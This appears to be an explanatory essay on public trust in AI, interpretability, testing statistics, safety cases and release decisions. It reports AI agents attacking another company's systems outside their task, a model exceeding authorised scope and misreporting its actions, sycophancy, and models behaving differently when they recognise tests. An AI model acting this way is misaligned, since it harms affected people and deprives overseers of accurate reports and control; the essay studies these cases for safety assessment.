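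| Participants | Measure | Difference with five more correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | 0.25 lower |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | About 0.5 lower |
| 1,006 American adults | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks (1 to 7) | 0.5 lower |
| 1,000 online participants | Openness to AI products and services (1 to 7) | 0.2 lower |
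| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks (1 to 7) | 0.25 lower |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a person in ten tasks (1 to 7) | 0.6 lower or 0.4 higher, depending on the task |

The effects are consistent but small. In the first five rows, test scores account for about 0.5% to 10% of the differences between people. The last row shows where the pattern reverses. People who knew less were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks such as checking facts for a news outlet.

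Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who thinks a joke requires a sense of humour will be amazed that a machine can tell one, while someone who knows about pattern matching will be less impressed. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and people with lower knowledge scores agreed more. In the sample of American adults, the sense of magic accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between knowledge and preference. The next study also measured awe, and the two feelings together accounted for at least half of the link, which was much weaker in that study. Magic is therefore probably part of the explanation, but how large a part is uncertain.

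Wanting to use AI is also different from trusting it. People with lower scores wanted to use AI more, even though they thought it was less capable and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. This fits the Pew findings, in which worry and use go together. It also fits experts' optimism, since people with high scores feared AI less, though they were pickier about what to use it for.

The studies don't show that teaching people about AI makes them less keen on it, because the researchers only measured what people already knew. The participants also weren't told that experts are baffled by AI. People can be awed by AI because they don't understand it, while still assuming that its developers do. Reading that the developers don't understand it either could deepen that awe, or it could make people wonder whether AI is safe to use.

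### What happens when people get an explanation

Telling people something about how a system works can make them more accepting of it. Tully and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tomaino and others, in which people refused a service by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they learned what the algorithm was for. Companies can explain a language model's objective in the same way without any progress in interpretability.

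More explanation isn't always better, though. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec described an experiment with 103 students on an online course, whose grades were based on other students' marks and adjusted by computer. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received a short explanation of how it worked. Adding the detailed figures behind the grade removed that benefit.

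More trust may not be an improvement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. When the AI also explained its advice, people became more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The person then accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates to 90%, those numbers rise to 72 and 18. The person trusts the AI more, but one in five of the accepted answers is still wrong. Trust is warranted to the extent that people accept the right answers and question the wrong ones.

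People can have good reason to trust a model without knowing how it works. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured what people learned from chatbots, which didn't require tracing circuits inside the models. Such results give people reason to rely on a chatbot for similar questions, at least until the model or the questions change. Trust is harder to justify in Whang's example of a patient who is told to have surgery "Because a computer said so." A good record on other patients supports the advice, but it doesn't show whether this patient is an exception.

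### Admitting uncertainty and disagreeing in public

Researchers in other fields have tested whether the public loses trust when experts admit the limits of what they know. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a number on a topic such as migration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly after the verbal warning.

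Open disagreement among experts seems to do more harm than other kinds of uncertainty. In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice compared experiments on several kinds. Disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects, while stating an error range generally had positive effects or none. Results were mixed for admitted gaps in knowledge, the kind closest to "we don't understand how it works".

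These findings apply only partly to AI. An unemployment figure can come with a range, but "nobody understands AI" can't, so it is more like the vague verbal warnings than the numerical ones. Trust in a number also differs from trust in a product. Readers judge a statistical office and its figure together when the office admits uncertainty, but a reader who hears Amodei admit that Anthropic doesn't understand its own models could reasonably think him more honest and trust Claude less.

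Much of the public disagreement between experts comes from using the word "understand" to mean different things, so people who hear it may lose trust in experts over a dispute that is partly about wording. If every expert said which kind of understanding they meant, the public would hear fewer false disagreements, though real ones would remain, such as how much of a model can be explained.

### Too wary, too impressed or rightly careful?

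The evidence that "we don't understand it" makes people too wary is weak. Americans are worried, but the polls don't link their worry to that statement, and many of their reasons are good. Vague admissions of uncertainty lower trust a little in other fields, so some effect is likely here. Showing that the effect is excessive would require evidence that people were turning down reliable help.

There is somewhat better evidence that people become too impressed, because those who see AI as magical tend to be more interested in using it. But this evidence is indirect, since it concerns people's own lack of knowledge about AI rather than their reaction to hearing that experts lack it. The charge that companies use mystery as marketing depends on a sense of magic increasing people's interest, and the studies of AI literacy can't establish that it does.

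The hope that people will become appropriately careful has the least direct support. Someone who learns that a chatbot's makers can't trace most of its answers might check an important one, or might just as plausibly do nothing because they don't know what to check. None of the experiments described here told randomly chosen people that experts don't understand language models and then measured how they used one.

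In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could show one group the Axios sentence, another a more precise version, and a third nothing about understanding. Everyone would then see 40 chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and decide which to accept. People would reject more of the right answers if the sentence made them too wary, and accept more of the wrong ones if it made them too impressed. Careful people would reject more of the wrong answers and keep the right ones. Researchers couldn't distinguish careful people from wary ones by asking only how much people trust AI.

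### Rewriting one sentence

The Axios statement that companies "don't know exactly why or how" language models work needs few changes. "Exactly" makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because hardly anyone knows exactly how anything works. "How" covers both the architecture, which the companies know in full, and the learned mechanism, which they mostly don't understand. "Why" could refer to the reason for one answer, the reason training succeeds, or the purpose of the system.

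The columnists' own explanation, that experts can't say why a model chooses particular words, shows that they mainly mean the mechanism. A version limited to that could read:

Companies that build large language models know how they designed and trained them, but usually can't trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

"Usually" allows for the quarter or so of prompts that Anthropic's researchers could partly trace in 2025. A reporter with room for another sentence could give that figure, since numbers seem to cost less trust than vague warnings. If the story is about safety, the reader also needs to know about prediction, which calls for a separate claim:

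Experts can measure how often a model fails a test, but they can't be sure what it will do with a request that nobody has tried.

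## How claims about understanding enter risk assessment

People who agree that nobody can be sure what a model will do with an untried request still disagree about how dangerous it is. Some treat the lack of understanding as a reason to think the risk is high. Others think we understand the models well enough to know they are harmless. Both arguments are usually stated in a single sentence, which hides the steps that fail.

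### "We don't understand it, so it is dangerous"

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Nobody knows the mechanism by which a large language model produces its answers.
2. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody can rule out that the model will do something dangerous.
3. If nobody can rule out dangerous behaviour, the risk is high.

The first premise is mostly true, since researchers can trace only some of a model's answers, and those incompletely.

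Engineers need to understand a model's mechanism to rule out some kinds of behaviour, but not all. A model with no connection to a bank can't transfer money, and an engineer can check the connection without knowing anything about the mechanism. Even knowing the mechanism wouldn't let engineers rule out everything, because programmers can't foresee everything their own programs will do. Nor would it make a model safe. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is extreme, write in If Anyone Builds It that reading an AI's thoughts "doesn’t automatically let you arrange it to your liking".

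The third premise is false. A train passenger can't rule out that the stranger opposite is carrying a knife, but that doesn't make it likely. The argument would also apply to a network that sorts photographs of flowers if nobody had traced its mechanism, yet nobody thinks such a network is a serious risk. If a leading language model is more dangerous than the flower network, the reason must be a difference between them, such as what the model can do or what people have connected it to.

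A weaker argument still holds. If a failure would kill a million people and its probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 100. Someone who can't show that the probability is lower than that can't show that the expected harm is lower either. The conclusion should be that nobody has shown the risk to be acceptable, not that the risk is high. Whether that is enough to stop a release depends on who has to prove what. Aircraft makers have to show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, while most software companies can release a product without showing that it is safe.

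Companies already use "cannot rule out", a phrase that gives no probability, as a reason for caution. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its coming Astra model and slowed the work down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did have these abilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI settled the question by testing what the model could do, and didn't need to know how the model did it.

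People who think the risk is high usually have better reasons than our ignorance of how the models work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano's reasons, given in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), are that AI abilities have been growing fast and that alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend, remains hard. Christiano also expects that AI could soon automate AI research, which would speed up progress further. Others can check and dispute these claims.

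Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is well aware of how little of a model's computation researchers can trace. Yet in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, November 2025), Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned" and worried about future ones. People who know equally little about how models work can therefore reach different views of the risk, depending on what else they believe.

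### "It only predicts text, so it can't be dangerous"

The opposite argument relies on the architecture and the training objective, which people do know:

1. A language model is a statistical system trained to predict the next token.
2. Such a system can do nothing except produce likely text.
3. Text by itself can't do serious harm.

The first premise describes only the first stage of training, since later stages reward whole answers and correct results.

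The second mistakes the objective for a limit on what a model can do. An objective only describes what training rewards, and a simple one can reward complicated abilities. Training text includes reports of security flaws, often followed by the code that exploits them, and a model lowers its error on those passages by getting better at writing such code. Natural selection has an even simpler criterion, leaving descendants, and it produced organisms as different as grass and cobras.

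The description "it predicts tokens" can't show whether a language model is safe. It is equally true of a model that refuses to help a burglar and one that agrees to.

The third premise was more plausible when people only read what models wrote. Today, software often carries out the commands in a model's text. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a group of its AI agents a coding benchmark to solve. Instead, the agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, entirely by producing tokens. According to Axios, one agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside the task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

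A narrower version of the argument works. A model is harmless if it can do very little, like the one that suggests words on a phone keyboard. A powerful model is also harmless if nobody reads or runs its output, because it then has no way to affect anything. Neither condition follows from the training objective. In 2023, investors gave two governments a different reason for reassurance, falsely claiming that the black box problem had been solved.

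### Medicines that nobody can fully explain

Many people take a position between these two arguments and hold that careful testing can justify using something nobody can explain. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Drug regulators want trial evidence that a medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its harms, but they don't insist on knowing the mechanism. American drug labels have to state when it is unknown.

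The comparison with medicines refutes the claim that people should never rely on what they can't explain. But before a medicine reaches its first volunteer, drug companies already know its chemical structure, have given it to animals, and have measured how quickly the body gets rid of it. They also ask for approval to treat a particular illness at a particular dose.

A hospital that wants a language model to summarise X-ray reports could come close to these conditions. It could test the model on a random sample of its own past reports, have doctors check the summaries, keep using the same version, and go on checking a few summaries each week. If the results were good, the hospital would have much the same kind of evidence for the model as it has for many of its medicines.

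The comparison with aspirin gets weaker as a model's uses get broader. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and a company that changes the molecule has to run new trials. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover, as happened in emergent misalignment.

Some people also try to make chatbots fail, which patients don't do with their medicine. Someone who finds a prompt that gets around the safeguards can pass it on to thousands of others, and it will usually work for them too, because all copies of a model have the same weights. A rare side effect that depends on a patient's own body can't spread this way.

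Finally, Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, whereas a drug has the same effect in a trial as at home.

Medical trials can also miss harms to people they leave out. In the late 1950s, doctors began giving the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, although nobody had properly tested its effects on a fetus. About 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Most adults tolerated the drug well, so more trials on the same kinds of adults would have kept producing reassuring results.

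### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a team gives a model 3,000 test prompts and it never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the team might have been lucky. If the model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

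p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 tests, it gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, all 3,000 tests would pass at most 5% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

For a service that handles a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means a million failures a day.

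| Tests without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, so a model that passes all 3,000 tests may never fail. A single failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. To show by testing alone that the model fails no more than once a day, the team would need it to pass 3 billion tests, as many as the requests the service handles in three days.

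The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. The team may have written 100 scenarios and made 30 slightly different versions of each. If the model treats all 30 versions of a scenario alike, the team has learned about as much as it would from 100 tests, and the limit is about 3%.

The most important assumption is that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. Suppose all 3,000 tests were in English, 5% of real requests are in other languages, and the model fails on 10% of those. Those failures alone make up 0.5% of all requests, or 5 million a day, which is five times the limit. The formula still holds, but only for requests in English.

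A team can do much better by testing the dangerous kinds of requests separately. If one request in 100,000 concerns dangerous chemicals, the service gets 10,000 of them a day. After 3,000 tests without a failure on a representative sample of those requests, the upper limit on the failure rate is again 0.1%, which now means at most 10 failures a day. This works only if the team knows in advance which requests are dangerous. Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases applies here too, because the team won't think to sample a kind of request it hasn't imagined.

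Understanding a model's mechanism would help evaluators predict from one test how the model will do on another. An engineer who has driven a 30-tonne lorry over a bridge doesn't need to repeat the test with a 20-tonne one, because she knows from structural theory that a lighter load of the same shape puts less stress on the beams. Nobody has a similar theory for ranking prompts by how hard they test a model. A model that refuses a blunt request for a poison may answer a politer one, so passing the test that seems harder is little evidence that it will pass the easier one.

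### What the official assessments ask for

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stated that developers "still understand little" about how their general-purpose models operate. It concluded that existing methods couldn't provide strong assurances against most of the harms such models might cause. This is the weaker argument from ignorance, and it is sound, because the conclusion is only about what anyone can guarantee, not about how likely the harms are.

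In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues similarly report that developers still can't reliably explain why a model gives a particular output, and can't offer the quantified assurances that people expect in mature safety-critical industries. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better knowledge of how models work might ease this dilemma, but so would better tests and better records of the harm AI actually does.

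Most current rules are about what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of several companies. In these policies, companies say when they will test a model and under what conditions they will stop developing it. They also say that they will try to bring out a model's full abilities, since a model may fail a test only because nobody gave it the right instructions or tools. A failed test therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous ability, though one success is enough to confirm it.

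OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bases decisions on these tests. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability, the company won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, which Astra was the first of its models to reach, the company also requires safeguards during development. A company can apply such rules without knowing how a model works internally, but it needs to measure the model's abilities well.

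Companies can follow the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code asks a company to define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to test which level its model has reached. The company then has to explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code also asks for a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the evidence. This is a sensible way to account for ignorance, because a company that knows little about how its model will behave has to stay further from an unacceptable level of risk, but doesn't have to assume the worst.

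OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the company's procedures for "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the AI Act. It covers models that the company has released. In some cases it also covers models that only its staff use, if the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

### Safety cases

Companies are starting to borrow a stricter method, the safety case, from industries such as nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer has to argue that the system is safe, while a critic only has to find a flaw in the argument.

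An AI company can give three kinds of reasons why a model won't cause a particular harm. They require different kinds of evidence.

| Reason | Evidence for it | What people need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | Skilled testers tried hard to get it to succeed, and it failed | What the model is capable of |
| Something would stop it | Tests of the software around the model | The surrounding system, which people designed |
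| The model could do it, but wouldn't | Good behaviour in tests, and perhaps evidence from inside the model | How its behaviour carries over to new situations |

As models become more capable, companies can use the first reason less often. OpenAI could no longer use it for hacking risks once Astra had reached the Critical level. The third reason is the hardest to support, and knowledge of the mechanism would help most there.

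In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

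OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November with a more detailed plan. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

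The plan relies on different reasons at different stages. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it isolates the model and monitors what it does. These precautions don't require anyone to know what the model has learned. Once employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so safety depends less on isolation and more on the model's good behaviour. As a model gets closer to public release, OpenAI therefore relies more on the third row of the table, where its evidence is weakest.

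Monitoring partly depends on what models write while they work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests how easy a model is to monitor, and a model that states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning is easier to catch. Written reasoning reveals more than the final answer does, but Claude's false account of how it adds shows that what a model writes can be wrong about the mechanism it used.

### What has decided real cases

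In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT became sycophantic, praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything users said. The company withdrew the update within days. Potts uses this case to argue that interpretability had not yet proved useful for safety. People noticed the problem in the model's answers, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or to particular weights, and no analysis of the model's internals had detected it beforehand.

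Knowing the training objective was a useful form of understanding in this example. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, so a model rewarded based on their ratings can be expected to agree with them more. It was possible to see this without examining the model's neurons, though OpenAI hadn't seen it before the release.

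The fault was also easy to notice because millions of people could see it on their screens, whereas deliberate deception would be harder to find.

The best later case for internal evidence is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Its system card, the testing report that Anthropic publishes with a model, included the experiment in which suppressing the model's awareness of tests raised its rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. If the model had been misbehaving 8% of the time in those tests, the chance of 100 clean results in a row would have been about 1 in 4,000. The clean results were good evidence of how the model behaved under test, but the internal experiment gave a reason to doubt that they applied elsewhere.

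Even so, the experiment didn't give a rate for real use, partly because the intervention may have had side effects. Anthropic released the model. The internal evidence was used to check the tests, but most of the assessment was still based on the model's behaviour.

By contrast, a year later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and the other on reporting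 its own actions.

All of these reasons concern the model's behaviour. OpenAI may have looked inside the model as well, but Jain's public explanation didn't depend on that. The company only had to show that the model fell short of a standard. It didn't have to show that the model would cause a disaster, or know why the model had become more deceptive.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is also much easier than proving that the new model almost never fails. Suppose the old model deceived users in 2% of tests and the new one in 4%. About 1,100 tests of each would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that either model deceives users less than once in a million requests would take about 3 million tests with no failures.

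Behavioural tests provide stronger grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. A bad result is a good reason to hold a model back even if nobody can explain it, but a good result is reassuring only to the extent that the tests are realistic. Understanding the cause of a bad result matters more when a company tries to repair the model. If the model was deceptive, for example, further training might remove the deception or only teach the model to hide it from the tests, and either would improve its score.

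Researchers are trying to develop tools to tell these apart. Axios quotes Google DeepMind describing its search for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Hubinger also expects auditors to need new techniques, including ones based on interpretability.

Outside assessors may soon have more opportunity to use them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, are known mainly for testing what models do. The other two study what happens inside models: Goodfire, where Cammarata works, and Transluce, which gave the demonstration with 9.11 and 9.9.
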